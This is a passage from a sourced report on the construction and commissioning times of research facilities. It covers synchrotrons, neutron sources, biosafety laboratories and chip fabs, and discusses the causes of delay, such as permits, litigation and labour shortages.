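The four finished Department of Energy machines took five to eight years from the start of construction to first users, and 10 to 14 years from approval. Rubin took 11 years from the start of construction to handover, and the European Spallation Source will take about 14 to reach first users. These are well-known machines rather than a random sample, so the ranges are only a rough guide.

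Reusing a tunnel doesn't seem to have made the two American upgrades quick. Construction took less time than on most of the other projects, but the department took six years to get from approval to construction at LCLS-II and nine at the Advanced Photon Source. It changed LCLS-II's design in 2013, after scientific advisers asked for a more ambitious machine.

China's speed advantage is also smaller here than in chip factories. The High Energy Photon Source was planned to take six and a half years to build, slightly longer than NSLS-II took, though its ring is about 70 percent longer. Construction began two years after approval, compared with four years for NSLS-II.

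"First beam" can refer to different stages. In September 2026, engineers at another Chinese synchrotron, in Hefei, produced an electron beam in its linear accelerator, the straight section that feeds the ring. Global Times' *China's new-generation synchrotron radiation facility achieves first beam* (2026) reports that the engineers still have to inject the beam into the storage ring, which produces the X-rays.

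### NSLS-II

NSLS-II, a synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory, replaced one that opened in 1982. Scientists at the laboratory began planning NSLS-II in about 2000, because the old machine was reaching its technical limits and they wanted a beam 10,000 times brighter. They held more than 20 workshops with future users and engineers to agree on the requirements. The project took five years to reach CD-0, the Department of Energy's formal approval of the need for a project, and another ten to finish, according to the department's *Ten Years and Nearly a Billion Dollars* (2019).

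The ring is half a mile around. Its magnets shift if the temperature changes, so the inside of the ring has to stay at 78°F. The builders also had to limit vibration from a nearby expressway and from Atlantic waves. Their schedule started with 5,000 activities and grew to 11,000.

Magnets were one of the biggest risks. The project needed 900, and no supplier could make them all, so the team signed seven contracts with five suppliers, several of them abroad. Some suppliers were late or stopped answering, and staff flew out to work with them. The team had also divided the ring into five identical sections that crews could build in any order, so if the magnets for one section were late, the crews could work on another. This kept the magnets off the critical path.

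The project was also lucky. After the 2008 financial crisis, a stimulus law provided $150 million of its funding early, just as builders were short of work. The team negotiated a lower price and finished the laboratory buildings almost a year ahead of schedule, but the whole project finished only three months early. Finishing the buildings sooner evidently did not speed up the machine by nearly as much, though the team also used spare money to add $68 million of optional features, which may have taken some of the time saved.

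The department is describing its own success and credits much of it to its management. Independent experts reviewed the project 54 times and made more than 1,300 recommendations, which may well have helped. The early money and the weak construction market also helped, and another project can't count on either.

### The European Spallation Source

Thirteen European countries are building the European Spallation Source (ESS) in Lund, Sweden. Researchers finished a first design in 2003, the partners chose Lund in 2009, and construction began in 2014. Many partners contribute equipment instead of cash, so the project depends on hundreds of deliveries from institutes in different countries. The founding statutes, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1478* (2015), capped the construction cost at €1.843 billion in January 2013 prices.

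| When the plan was current | Users expected | Change to cost or scope |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 2023 | At least €150 million over budget; 2 megawatts of beam power at first, 5 by 2025 |
| June 2018 | 2023 | — |
| Before December 2021 | late 2025 (full operation) | — |
| December 2021 | late 2027 (full operation) | About €550 million more; scope of 15 instruments and 2 megawatts |
| October 2023 | November 2026 (first users) | — |
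| April 2026 | early 2028 (first users) | 7 to 10 instruments at first |

Science|Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip* (2017) attributed the first overrun to the prices of concrete, steel, staff and earthquake insurance. ESS kept its opening date by accepting less beam power at the start. Its director, John Womersley, said this would delay capabilities without removing any.

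The target building at ESS was running late in 2018 because ESS had to change the design to meet stricter earthquake and security standards, which Sweden had adopted after the Fukushima nuclear accident (ESS 2018). Managers reviewed tens of thousands of linked tasks and concluded that the facility could still open to users in 2023. An outside expert panel endorsed the plan, but within about three years ESS had postponed full operation to late 2025.

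In December 2021 the member countries approved another two-year delay. ESS (2021) blamed technical problems and the pandemic, which had held up suppliers and work on site. By then the builder, Skanska, was about to hand over the last of the 23 buildings. The buildings took about seven years, and users will have to wait at least six more before they can run experiments. Even if Skanska had worked twice as fast, users would probably not have arrived much sooner, because the accelerator, target and instruments would still have been unfinished.

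The latest delay at ESS began in November 2025, when a brief loss of power damaged the moderator, which slows neutrons to a speed the instruments can use. ESS had already ordered a second moderator from the Jülich research centre in Germany as an eventual replacement, and decided to install that one instead. ESS's *On the Road to Science* (2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the goal for welcoming scientists. By April 2026, the plan was to receive the new moderator on October 15, send protons to the target on January 27, 2027 and open to users in early 2028, according to slides by the science director (Fragneto, 2026, *European Spallation Source update*).

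Engineers used the wait to run the accelerator for about four months in 2026, sending its beam into a block that absorbs it safely. ESS (2026) reports that they raised the pulse length, pulse rate and current to the levels full power requires, but only one at a time. Instrument builders can also work in the shielded area around the target throughout 2026, which would have been impossible with the beam on the target. ESS therefore expects to have three more instruments ready for the first neutrons than it had planned.

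The cost is harder to follow than the schedule. About €400 million of the €550 million added in 2021 was for operating costs in 2026 and 2027. IFE (2026), a Norwegian partner institute, puts the total budget at about €3.5 billion but doesn't explain what this covers. That is nearly twice the original cap, but it is probably in later prices and may include more operating costs, so the construction overrun is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

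ESS planned to take about nine years from the start of construction to first users and now expects to take almost 14, an overrun of about 50 percent. A forecaster in 2014 who applied the overruns from the Swiss nuclear class (40 percent at P50 and 104 percent at P80) would have predicted first users in about 2027 at P50 and about 2032 at P80. The P50 date is much closer to the current estimate than the official date was, but one project can't show that this is the right class for neutron sources.

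### GAO's reviews

The research projects in GAO's 2008 review generally fared better than ESS. The review covered 42 Office of Science projects that were completed or under way in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Of the 27 completed projects, 24 met their cost target, 21 were on time, and 20 did both. Nine of the 15 unfinished projects were on track to meet both targets. GAO counted an overrun of less than 10 percent as meeting the target, and took its figures from the laboratories because it did not fully trust the Department of Energy's database.

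These results count a $5.9 million electrical upgrade as heavily as the $1.4 billion Spallation Neutron Source. Of the four projects that had missed both targets or were expected to, all were research machines:

- A neutrino experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, finished 17 months late and 23 percent over its cost target.
- The SPEAR 3 upgrade, which rebuilt a California synchrotron, finished 14 months late and 18 percent over.
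- The first LCLS X-ray laser was unfinished.
- A fusion experiment at Princeton was unfinished, with an expected delay of four and a half years and a cost increase of 91 percent.

Someone planning a new research machine should therefore expect somewhat worse odds than 20 in 27.

GAO credited the Office of Science's frequent reviews. For example, the department's rules required one review of each American contribution to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but the office held 17. But GAO relied largely on officials' opinions and did not compare similar projects with and without the extra reviews. The rest of the department had a much worse record, but it had harder work, such as cleaning up nuclear waste.

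The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds telescopes, research ships and polar stations, has had more trouble with schedules recently. GAO's *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026) found that four of the NSF's seven major projects under construction had slipped by 4 to 27 months since June 2024. None had exceeded its authorised cost. The longest delay was for three research ships, whose shipyard lacked workers and space.

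The Rubin Observatory's scheduled completion slipped by 10 months, from March 2025 to January 2026. By July 2025 the observatory could meet its minimum requirements for short periods, and the construction team handed it to the operators that October. A few minor items were due to take until June 2026. Rubin was finished in 2025 or 2026, depending on which of these events counts as completion.

The 10-month figure also leaves out most of Rubin's delay, because GAO compared the latest schedule with the one from a year earlier. When NSF approved construction in 2014, it expected the telescope to begin its survey in 2022. Likewise, Rubin stayed within its authorised cost of $571 million only because NSF had already raised the limit by 21 percent, from $473 million.

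### How a slow project can look punctual

An overrun measured from a late baseline leaves out the time spent before the baseline was set. The Department of Energy approved the need for LCLS-II in 2010 but set its baseline only in 2016, with completion due in June 2022. If the builders had met that date, the project would have had no overrun despite taking 12 years. They produced the first X-rays 15 months after the due date, a delay of about 20 percent measured from 2016.

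Changing the baseline can also hide an overrun. The SPEAR 3 upgrade began with a target of $49 million, which rose to $53 million when its funders asked for a more capable machine. The final cost was $58 million, after money arrived more slowly than planned. That is 18 percent over the original target, which fails GAO's test, but 9 percent over the revised one, which would have passed.

Adding contingency to a budget or schedule makes it easier to meet but doesn't make the work cheaper or faster. For example, reviewers told the teams building American parts of the Large Hadron Collider's detectors to set aside more money for surprises, and GAO expected the teams to finish within 2 percent of the resulting budgets.

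Owners can also meet a target by building less. Since 2008, NSF's "No Cost Overrun" policy has required estimates to include enough contingency for all foreseeable risks, and a project in trouble normally has to cut its scope before NSF asks for more money. NSF originally planned six buildings at its main Antarctic station under one project. It cut four in 2022 and a fifth in 2024, leaving only the lodging. GAO nevertheless lists the project as within its authorised cost of $410 million, which NSF had not yet adjusted for the dropped buildings. NSF plans to build at least one of them under another programme, with a separate budget.

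The Spallation Neutron Source is a more disputed case. Its baseline described 10 instruments, but the project delivered 5. In 2001 the department's inspector general concluded that the Office of Science had compromised the machine's scientific mission to avoid asking Congress for more money. The office replied that the 10 had only been placeholders and that the 5 it chose were technically better. GAO couldn't settle the matter because the machine's official goals were too vague. The neutron source opened on budget, but with 5 instruments instead of 10, it had room for fewer experiments.

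Scope cuts can make a project look exceptionally efficient. GAO lists a detector upgrade at Fermilab as finishing four months early and 64 percent under its $30.4 million target, but Fermilab had cancelled the upgrade's main component, a new silicon tracker, in 2003. One of the neutrino experiment's cuts, from three detector modules to two, doesn't appear in any comparison because planners made it before the project had a baseline.

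### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider, the largest American machine of this kind, never opened. It was designed to collide protons in an 87-kilometre underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987, when the estimated cost was about $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $10 billion, other countries had contributed little, and Congress was looking for ways to reduce the deficit. Congress cancelled the project that October, after crews had dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel and the government had spent about $2 billion.

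The Super Collider was cancelled before it was finished, so a reference class of completed machines would leave it out. Such cancellations were common in the Department of Energy at the time. GAO reported in 1997 that, over a 16-year period, the department started 80 projects costing more than $100 million each, terminated 31 of them and completed 15. Most were not research machines, so the cancellation rate may not apply to synchrotrons.

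Agencies have also cancelled smaller machines. The department cancelled the Princeton fusion experiment in May 2008, the same month GAO published its report. NSF ended an airborne radar project in August 2025 after a subcontractor raised its price by about $18 million. NSF has also stopped funding the design of the Thirty Meter Telescope because it can't afford two telescopes that each cost billions of dollars.

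CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, saved money on digging by putting the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had built for an earlier machine. The collider still took 14 years from approval in 1994 to the first beam in 2008.

### Beamlines and instruments

A synchrotron needs a finished accelerator to run experiments, but how many it can run depends on its number of instruments. Suppose each instrument runs for 200 days a year and an experiment takes four days. A synchrotron with 28 instruments could then support 1,400 experiments a year and one with 60 could support 3,000, although the accelerator would cost about the same in both cases.

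NSLS-II had 28 beamlines by May 2019, nearly four years after it opened, and has room for 60. Even at the same average rate, adding the other 32 would take more than four more years. This gradual expansion was partly a choice, because the Department of Energy had planned to add instruments in phases so that each could use the latest technology. But the official completion date and the project's early finish refer to a machine with less than half of its eventual capacity.

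A single instrument can take as long to develop as a factory takes to build. ECNS's *China's 'super microscope' achieves milestone with neutron beam output* (2026) reports that the first new beamline in the expansion of the China Spallation Neutron Source produced neutrons in March 2026, after five years of work. Construction of the expansion started in 2024, so the developers must have begun work on the beamline about three years earlier. If they had waited for construction to start, the beamline would probably have been ready in 2029, when the whole expansion is due to finish.

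A neutron source's capacity also depends on its beam power, because a more powerful beam usually produces more neutrons and lets researchers collect enough data in less time. ECNS reports that the Chinese source has shortened its experiments by raising its power, which recently reached 185 kilowatts and should reach 500 kilowatts with the expansion.

ESS will open well short of its full capacity in both instruments and beam power. Fragneto expects 7 to 10 of the 15 instruments to be available at the start of user experiments. The accelerator is capable of 2 megawatts, but the project's goal is to demonstrate about 500 kilowatts by the end of construction. If the beam is still at 500 kilowatts when users arrive, each instrument will receive roughly a quarter of the neutrons it would get at full power, and 7 to 10 instruments could together collect data at about 12 to 17 percent of the facility's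 full rate. The number of experiments may not fall that far, because researchers also spend time changing samples and setting up equipment, which takes as long at any power.

Upgrading an old machine avoids much of this slow start because many of its instruments are already there, but the upgrade can shut them all down. The Advanced Photon Source switched off in April 2023 to have its ring replaced. The new ring stored its first beam a year later, and dozens of beamlines had no X-rays in the meantime. If several synchrotrons upgraded at once to meet a surge in demand, researchers would have fewer instruments until the work was finished.

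New instruments also compete with unfinished ones for money and staff. ESS invited proposals for its next instruments and had received 23 by March 2026. It has asked its scientific advisers to weigh them against completing the instruments under construction, some of which will open with reduced features. Its governing council is due to receive a final list in December 2026, before the source has produced any neutrons for the first 15 instruments.

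## How long do laboratory buildings take?

Researchers do most chemistry and biology experiments at benches with off-the-shelf equipment, without needing an accelerator. No government or trade body appears to publish build times for these laboratories as SEMI does for fabs, so the evidence comes from a few well-documented buildings and from audits that group laboratories with ships and supercomputers.

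### Why laboratories take longer than offices

Much of the difference comes from ventilation. An office can recirculate most of its air, but a chemistry laboratory has to discharge its air outdoors because it may carry fumes. Chemists handle toxic or volatile substances in fume hoods, which are cabinets with a sliding glass front from which a fan draws air up to the roof. A hood that is 1.5 metres wide and open by 45 centimetres, with air entering at half a metre per second, removes about 1,200 cubic metres an hour, enough to replace the air in a 50-square-metre room eight times. A building with 100 hoods needs large ducts and shafts, so architects have to know roughly how many hoods to expect before they fix the height of each floor. Engineers then have to balance the airflow in the finished system, because opening one hood can change the airflow in the next.

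Exhaust fans and freezers full of samples need backup generators. Electron microscopes need stiff floors, usually low in the building, so that footsteps and traffic don't blur the image. Fire codes typically limit how much flammable liquid each fire-separated area may hold, with lower limits on higher floors, so chemistry labs can't simply go at the top of a tower. Corrosive, biological and radioactive waste each need their own treatment or storage.

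Experienced builders do all of this routinely. But the design depends on what the occupants plan to do, and they may not have decided.

### The Francis Crick Institute

Four British research organisations announced the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in central London, in December 2007. A month later, the House of Commons Innovation, Universities and Skills Committee's *First Report* gave the cost as £500 million, plus £85 million for the land, and the opening date as 2013. The MPs doubted both figures. The partners had not appointed designers or spoken to the local council, and a committee of scientists still had to decide what research the building would house and whether it needed high-security laboratories.

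The council approved the plans for the Francis Crick Institute, then called the UK Centre for Medical Research & Innovation, in December 2010 (Construction Briefing, *Laing O’Rourke wins medical contract*, 2011). When site work was due to begin, the partners expected to move in during 2015 (Tradeline, *Site Work Begins for UK Centre for Medical Research & Innovation*, 2011). Builders finished in August 2016. Scientists were moving in by November, and the institute expected to reach full capacity in 2017 (Francis Crick Institute, 2016).

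| Stage | Ended | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to planning approval | December 2010 | 36 |
| Planning approval to site work | April 2011 | 4 |
| Site work to finished building | August 2016 | 64 |
| Total | | 104 |

The Francis Crick Institute opened about three years later than the 2008 plan had set, and about one year later than the 2011 plan. Arup's *Her Majesty The Queen opens the Francis Crick Institute London* credits its project managers with starting work on the basement ahead of the original programme, but this evidently did not keep the opening on schedule.

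The final cost was £650 million. That is 11 percent above the 2008 estimate if it includes the land, and 30 percent above if it doesn't. Tradeline gives a floor area of 850,000 square feet, or about 79,000 square metres, so the institute cost roughly £8,200 per square metre.

These figures exclude an earlier plan by one of the partners, the Medical Research Council, to move its largest institute to the site of a former London hospital, which the council bought in 2006 for £28 million. It gave up the plan after the estimated cost rose from £320 million to £367 million in under 18 months.

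The Crick is unusually large. A Boston laboratory less than a quarter of its size took about 31 months to build. On this thin evidence, two to three years of construction seems a fair guess for a mid-sized research building, and five years for one like the Crick. Funding, design and planning can take up to three years before construction starts, though converting an existing building may avoid some of that.

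### Audits of British science projects

The closest thing to a dataset is the National Audit Office's *BIS's capital investment in science projects* (2016), which covers government-funded projects costing more than £2 million. Of 20 that had recently come into operation, none was more than a year late and 16 stayed within budget. Ten older projects did worse, with three exceeding their budgets by more than 10 percent. One of the three, an Antarctic research station, opened four years late and 46 percent over budget.

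These results don't show how long a laboratory takes to build, because the audit's summary gives delays rather than durations and doesn't separate laboratories from other projects. It also leaves out projects that had not opened. Still, "no more than a year late" is a much better record than that of the large research machines, and it matches the Crick's delay from its 2011 plan.

The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) found that some early business cases had seriously underestimated how hard the projects would be, and that the funding agency had fixed budgets before anyone understood the costs. By their own assessment, 58 percent of the agency's current projects face no major threat to their goals.

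Both audits also found wasted capacity in existing facilities. Between 2006 and 2014, Britain's ISIS neutron source ran for fewer days than it could have because it lacked money for electricity and technicians. By 2026, English universities needed an estimated £5.6 billion to restore their research facilities to full working order. Some repairs would presumably add capacity sooner than a new building could.

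### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), known in Britain as containment levels. The descriptions in the table come from the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility’s Design* (2026), and the examples come from Saris (2013), a US court ruling in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al*.

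| Level | Hazard | Examples | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Minimal | — | Controlled access, limited protective equipment |
| BSL-2 | Moderate | — | Controlled access, limited protective equipment |
| BSL-3 | Serious | Anthrax, plague, SARS | Self-closing double doors, stronger protective equipment, airtight rooms in some circumstances |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous | Ebola, Marburg, Lassa | As BSL-3, but always airtight |

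BSL-4 microbes belong at the top level because they cause deadly diseases that doctors can't treat. They aren't necessarily the most contagious, and some BSL-3 microbes may pose a greater risk to the public.

In Boston, the BSL-4 rooms sit in the middle of the building and are structurally separate from the rest. Air flows only inwards, the airlock doors can't open at the same time, and all exhaust air passes through two fine filters. Before anyone brings in a pathogen, engineers have to show that every seal, damper and alarm works. To use the most dangerous microbes, known as select agents, an American laboratory must also register with a federal programme whose inspectors visit the site and check the commissioning records. A BSL-4 laboratory can't open with a leaking seal or a missing test record, problems that an ordinary laboratory could fix after opening.

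### Boston University

In September 2003 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) granted Boston University's medical centre $128 million for a laboratory with BSL-3 and BSL-4 rooms in a crowded part of the city. Miller, in *NIH OKs embattled Boston biolab*, reported that construction would start in February 2006 and finish by August 2008. It finished only a month late, in September 2008, and cost $200 million, according to BU Today's *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation*. Jahnke (2006), in *Court ruling says Biosafety lab construction may continue*, had given an estimate of $178 million.

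Residents sued in May 2006, arguing that the NIH had not properly assessed the danger to the neighbourhood. Judge Patti Saris let construction continue while the agency did more work on its assessment. In November 2007 a committee of independent experts called the agency's new draft "not sound and credible". The following month, when the building was already 70 percent complete, the state's highest court found serious flaws in a separate state review, as The Scientist's *Another bump for Boston biolab* (2007) reported. The NIH appointed new advisers and took until July 2012 to finish a 2,700-page assessment, which compared the Boston site with a suburban and a rural one. It found the risk to the public extremely low at all three.

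Saris accepted the assessment in September 2013, and a state court rejected the last challenge in May 2014. By then the building had been finished for more than five years, and CIDRAP's *Steps move Boston lab closer to BSL-4 work* notes that researchers had done only BSL-2 work there during the lawsuits. Most of the delay came from redoing the risk assessment rather than from court hearings. The independent experts' criticism suggests that the residents' complaint was reasonable, even though the final assessment went against them.

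Inspection and approval took several more years. BU Today's *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light* (2017) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) approved BSL-4 work in December 2016, after a review of more than three years. The city's health commission approved it a year later, and the first Ebola samples arrived in August 2018, according to When and Where in Boston's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built*.

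The university had planned to open in autumn 2008, as soon as construction ended, which left no time for any of this. If the CDC, the city and the final preparations had taken just as long without the lawsuits, BSL-4 work would have started in about 2013. The lawsuits therefore account for only about half of the ten-year delay, unless the dispute also slowed the regulators.

The time spent on staff training is harder to separate. Boston University submitted its *BSL-4 Training Plan* (2014) with its application to the city, so training probably overlapped with the inspections.

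### The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, will be the first American laboratory able to keep cattle and other large animals at BSL-4. The Department of Homeland Security built it for the Department of Agriculture (USDA). The government asked for a plan in 2004, chose the site in 2009, finished the design in 2012 and broke ground on the laboratory in 2015.

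The Associated Press (2019) reported that NBAF was supposed to open in 2018 and that its cost had grown by hundreds of millions of dollars to $1.25 billion. Homeland Security's site manager still called the project on time and on budget, presumably by a later baseline. GAO (2020) found that the pandemic delayed construction by at least two and a half months. Homeland Security reported construction complete in May 2022, after about seven years.

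The trouble came during commissioning, and the inspector general's timeline does not mention litigation. Outside reviewers told USDA in October 2023 that the building's design and construction had no major faults, but that the contractor had not done some of the required tests. They listed 5 failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing results. USDA took over the building in February 2024 anyway, believing this was the quickest way to finish the work, and later hired a contractor to commission it again. That contractor also found physical faults, including poorly sealed rooms and an unreliable air supply, many of them in hundreds of places. USDA's own staff found animal pens that could not hold animals during cleaning.

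A 2019 agreement between the two departments made Homeland Security responsible for commissioning but did not specify that the work had to meet the requirements for select agents. Including that condition might have saved years. The inspector general works for USDA and interviewed only USDA staff, so Homeland Security might explain the failure differently.

USDA now expects to register the BSL-3 laboratories in spring 2027. The end of 2026, the date given in Kansas Reflector's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational*, is USDA's deadline for submitting the documents. BSL-4 work has no date. In 2025, USDA stopped research at the laboratory NBAF is replacing, so the project has so far reduced the country's capacity for this research.

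### Harlow

In 2006, the agency that ran Britain's public health laboratories at Porton Down first identified the need to replace them. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the UK Health Security Agency’s health security campus programme* (2024), the first plan put the cost at £530 million and completion in 2021. The agency's successor bought a site at Harlow in 2017. By 2023, the estimated cost had reached £3.2 billion and the earliest date for full operation was 2036.

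Indecision caused much of the delay. The UK government suspended most construction contracts from 2022 while it reconsidered the cost. In May 2024 a parliamentary committee complained that work had stopped and that ministers had no timetable for deciding where to continue. The government recommitted to Harlow in July 2025, with £250 million to spend during the current Parliament, according to its *Huge biosecurity centre investment to boost pandemic protection*.

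BDC Magazine's *Kier Set for Return as £3bn Harlow Health Security Campus Moves Back* (2026) reports that ministers have since approved a £3.52 billion business case. That figure includes tax, inflation and the cost of moving, so it isn't directly comparable with the £530 million, which was in 2015 prices. Officials want to bring back Kier, the builder they had chosen for the BSL-4 building, because finding another could take 12 to 18 months and only three British firms can do such work.

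Early works should start in 2028 and main construction in late 2029. Staff will begin validating the new laboratories in early 2034, while the old ones keep running, and the whole campus should be operating by September 2038. The plan allows just over four years for construction and about four and a half for testing and moving in. Judging by Boston and NBAF, that looks realistic. The agency would also keep its existing capacity during the move, which USDA has failed to do, but it would need enough trained staff for both sets of laboratories.

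| | Boston | NBAF | Harlow (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 31 months | about 7 years | about 4 years |
| Litigation | 8 years, nearly 6 of them after construction | no reported delay | no reported delay |
| Testing and inspection | more than 4 years, partly during the lawsuits | about 5 years to BSL-3 | up to 4.5 years, including the move |
| Staff training | probably during inspection | no separate figure | probably during validation |
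| First BSL-4 work | August 2018 | no date | by September 2038 |

### From finished building to first experiment

The type of experiment affects the wait after construction more than it affects construction time. The table shows the months from the end of construction until researchers could start.

| Type of work | Crick | Boston | NBAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biology | 3 at most | — | — |
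| BSL-1 | — | — | 13 |
| BSL-2 | — | about 42 | 21 |
| BSL-3 | — | about 64 | about 60 (planned) |
| BSL-4 | — | 119 | no date |

Boston's BSL-2 figure mostly reflects the legal dispute, and arranging a handover between two departments delayed NBAF's lower biosafety levels. A BSL-2 laboratory in an ordinary university building should open much sooner. The BSL-3 figures are probably also too high for a typical laboratory, since both buildings contained BSL-4 rooms and attracted unusual scrutiny.

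Even the BSL-4 record may be unrepresentative. North America had 11 BSL-4 laboratories by 2017, and nobody appears to have published comparable opening dates for all of them. Laboratories that opened without trouble would have left far fewer records than Boston and NBAF, which are well documented because residents sued over the Boston laboratory and auditors investigated NBAF.

Researchers can avoid some of the wait by choosing a different experiment. For example, they can study many features of a dangerous virus at BSL-2 by putting its surface proteins on a harmless virus. But they still need a BSL-4 laboratory to test whether a drug protects an animal from live Ebola.

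## What causes the delays?

Lawsuits and a disputed risk assessment kept most research out of Boston University's finished laboratory for more than five years. Few projects face such strong opposition. Most lose time because permits, skilled workers, equipment or electricity arrive late, or because the owner decides to slow down. People who write about one of these causes often want money or a new law to deal with it, so they have a reason to exaggerate it. A late permit or machine doesn't make a project finish later if something else would have held it up just as long.

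The 19-month gap in build times between American and Taiwanese fabs is hard to explain. Exyte attributes it to complex regulation and a less experienced workforce, while TechSpot ranks Taiwan's experience first. The permits needed to break ground can't be the main cause, because most of the gap arises during construction. TechSpot also reports that an American company had a very large fab built in Taiwan in about 20 months, which suggests location matters more than ownership.

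### What permits protect

A fab can pollute the air, cover wetlands and produce hazardous waste, and its owner doesn't always have a financial reason to prevent the damage. A 2017 White House report justified permits on these grounds, according to VerWey, but added that the process can be "slow, unpredictable, and lacking in transparency". These are some of the federal laws he lists:

| Law | What it protects | What it requires |
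|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Air quality | Permits to build and to operate a source of pollution |
| Clean Water Act | Rivers, streams and wetlands | A permit to put soil or rock in them, and a plan for storm water |
| Endangered Species Act | Threatened plants and animals | Consultation before construction |
| National Historic Preservation Act | Historic places | Consultation before construction |
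| Superfund law | People and land near contaminated soil | A permit to dig the soil up |
| National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) | The environment in general | A study of the effects before a "major federal action" |

NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a decision, such as granting a permit or a subsidy, before making it, but doesn't forbid any particular damage. The most thorough kind of study is an environmental impact statement. VerWey cites a White House count of 1,276 statements from 2010 to 2018, which took four and a half years on average.

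That average is a poor estimate for fabs. Agencies write full environmental impact statements for only a small share of their decisions, mostly on large or disputed projects such as highways, and a private fab with no federal money may not need one. NEPA therefore probably had little to do with the slowdown in American fab construction during the 2010s. VerWey worried instead that if the subsidies Congress was then debating counted as major federal actions, they could delay the fabs they were meant to speed up.

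Air permits are a more likely cause of delay, because a builder traditionally can't start without one. The 2017 report called them "the primary barrier" to timely permitting and found that they could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later set itself a goal of six months.

A working fab may need new air permits too, because changing its machines can change its emissions. Regulators tried a flexible permit for Intel's fab in Aloha, Oregon, which capped emissions and let the company make changes under the cap without further approval. Intel made 150 to 200 changes this way, and VerWey reports that the permit saved "hundreds of business days". Because the cap still limited pollution, this is good evidence that regulators can sometimes reduce delays without giving up environmental protection. The permit sped up the ramp and later equipment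 changes rather than the original construction. A laboratory that kept replacing its instruments could benefit similarly if its emissions required a permit.

Local approval is less predictable. GlobalFoundries could not develop its site in Malta, New York, until two town boards changed their zoning. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* reports that the Korean chipmaker SK hynix needed seven hours to persuade a city council in Indiana to approve its plant, because residents objected to rezoning land near their homes. In Arizona, residents worried about water and traffic threatened to sue over Amkor's proposed $2 billion chip-packaging plant.

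Singapore's government avoids much of this wait by preparing industrial estates, with roads and power, before a company applies. The preparation still takes time, but it doesn't count towards any one fab's build time.

### Changes to US permitting since 2024

The Building Chips in America Act of October 2024 dealt with the problem VerWey had foreseen. It exempted subsidies under the CHIPS Act (the 2022 law that pays companies to make chips in the United States) from NEPA if construction had begun by the end of 2024, if the subsidy consisted only of loans or loan guarantees, or if grants covered no more than 10 percent of the cost. The exemption applied only to the subsidy. A company that wanted to fill in a wetland still needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which could require its own NEPA review, and state laws still applied.

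The government made broader changes in 2025:

- The White House withdrew the NEPA rules that had applied to all agencies, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. It made the withdrawal final in January 2026.
- The Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about how much a review has to cover.
- Congress let developers pay a fee to have an impact statement finished within a year.
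- The EPA said that builders could start on parts of a plant that emit nothing before they had an air permit.

Too little time has passed to measure the effect on finished fabs. The EPA's change may matter most, because a shell takes about a year to build and emits nothing until the machines inside it run. If the air permit also takes a year, doing both at once could save up to a year, though the owner might have to alter the shell if the regulator asked for changes. Faster reviews are also risky, because opponents can challenge a careless one in court. Boston lost years because its first risk assessments were poor.

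### Micron in New York

Micron, an American memory chip maker, announced in October 2022 that it would spend up to $100 billion over 20 years or more on a group of fabs in Clay, near Syracuse. It planned to start construction in 2024. In June 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that the environmental review was late and that the public could comment until August. The final impact statement came out that November. *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* (Morales, 2026) reports that Micron has since broken ground. The ceremony took place in January 2026, 39 months after the announcement, whereas Exyte allows 14 months for permits and design before construction starts on an American fab.

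Micron still needed the review despite the 2024 exemption, because the site contains wetlands and New York has its own environmental review law. Micron broke ground about two months after the final environmental impact statement, which suggests that the review was holding up construction by then.

It's less clear that Micron would have started in 2024 if it had had its permits. Memory prices had collapsed, and the company lost almost $6 billion in its 2023 financial year. In June 2025, after demand had recovered, it decided to open a second fab in Idaho before the first one in New York. The review probably delayed the New York project by at least half a year, and possibly by two years, but some of that delay would have suited Micron anyway.

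The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that delay costs $5 million a day for a $20 billion fab, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $1.8 billion a year, or 9 percent of the fab's cost, which is roughly the return investors might expect on the money. The estimate therefore applies better to a finished fab that can't open than to a site where construction hasn't started, because Micron had spent little of the $20 billion before it broke ground. Micron did lose the chance to sell chips sooner, which could be a large loss if memory is scarce.

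### Too few builders

McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs*, an undated article published after the CHIPS Act, calls the shortage of skilled labour the greatest challenge in building American fabs. It estimates that the United States would need 200,000 to 300,000 more electricians, welders, pipe fitters and other craft workers to complete about $400 billion of planned projects through 2028. These projects include fabs, battery factories and data centres, which all compete for the same workers.

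A shortage of general labourers would slow work on the shell. Labour shortages delay fit-out more, because much of that work is connecting pipes, cables and ducts, which only trained people can do. Workers from other kinds of construction can learn to build cleanrooms, but McKinsey expects a steep learning curve and notes that some builders hesitate even to bid on a fab.

Poor planning may explain part of the shortage. McKinsey found that construction workers spend about 30 percent of their time on effective work, compared with about 60 percent in manufacturing. If better planning raised that share to 40 percent, the same crew would do a third more work in a day. McKinsey sells advice on better planning, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its best example is also modest. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* says one project saved eight weeks after setting up a central system to track progress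 and risks.

### The shortfall of 157,000 workers

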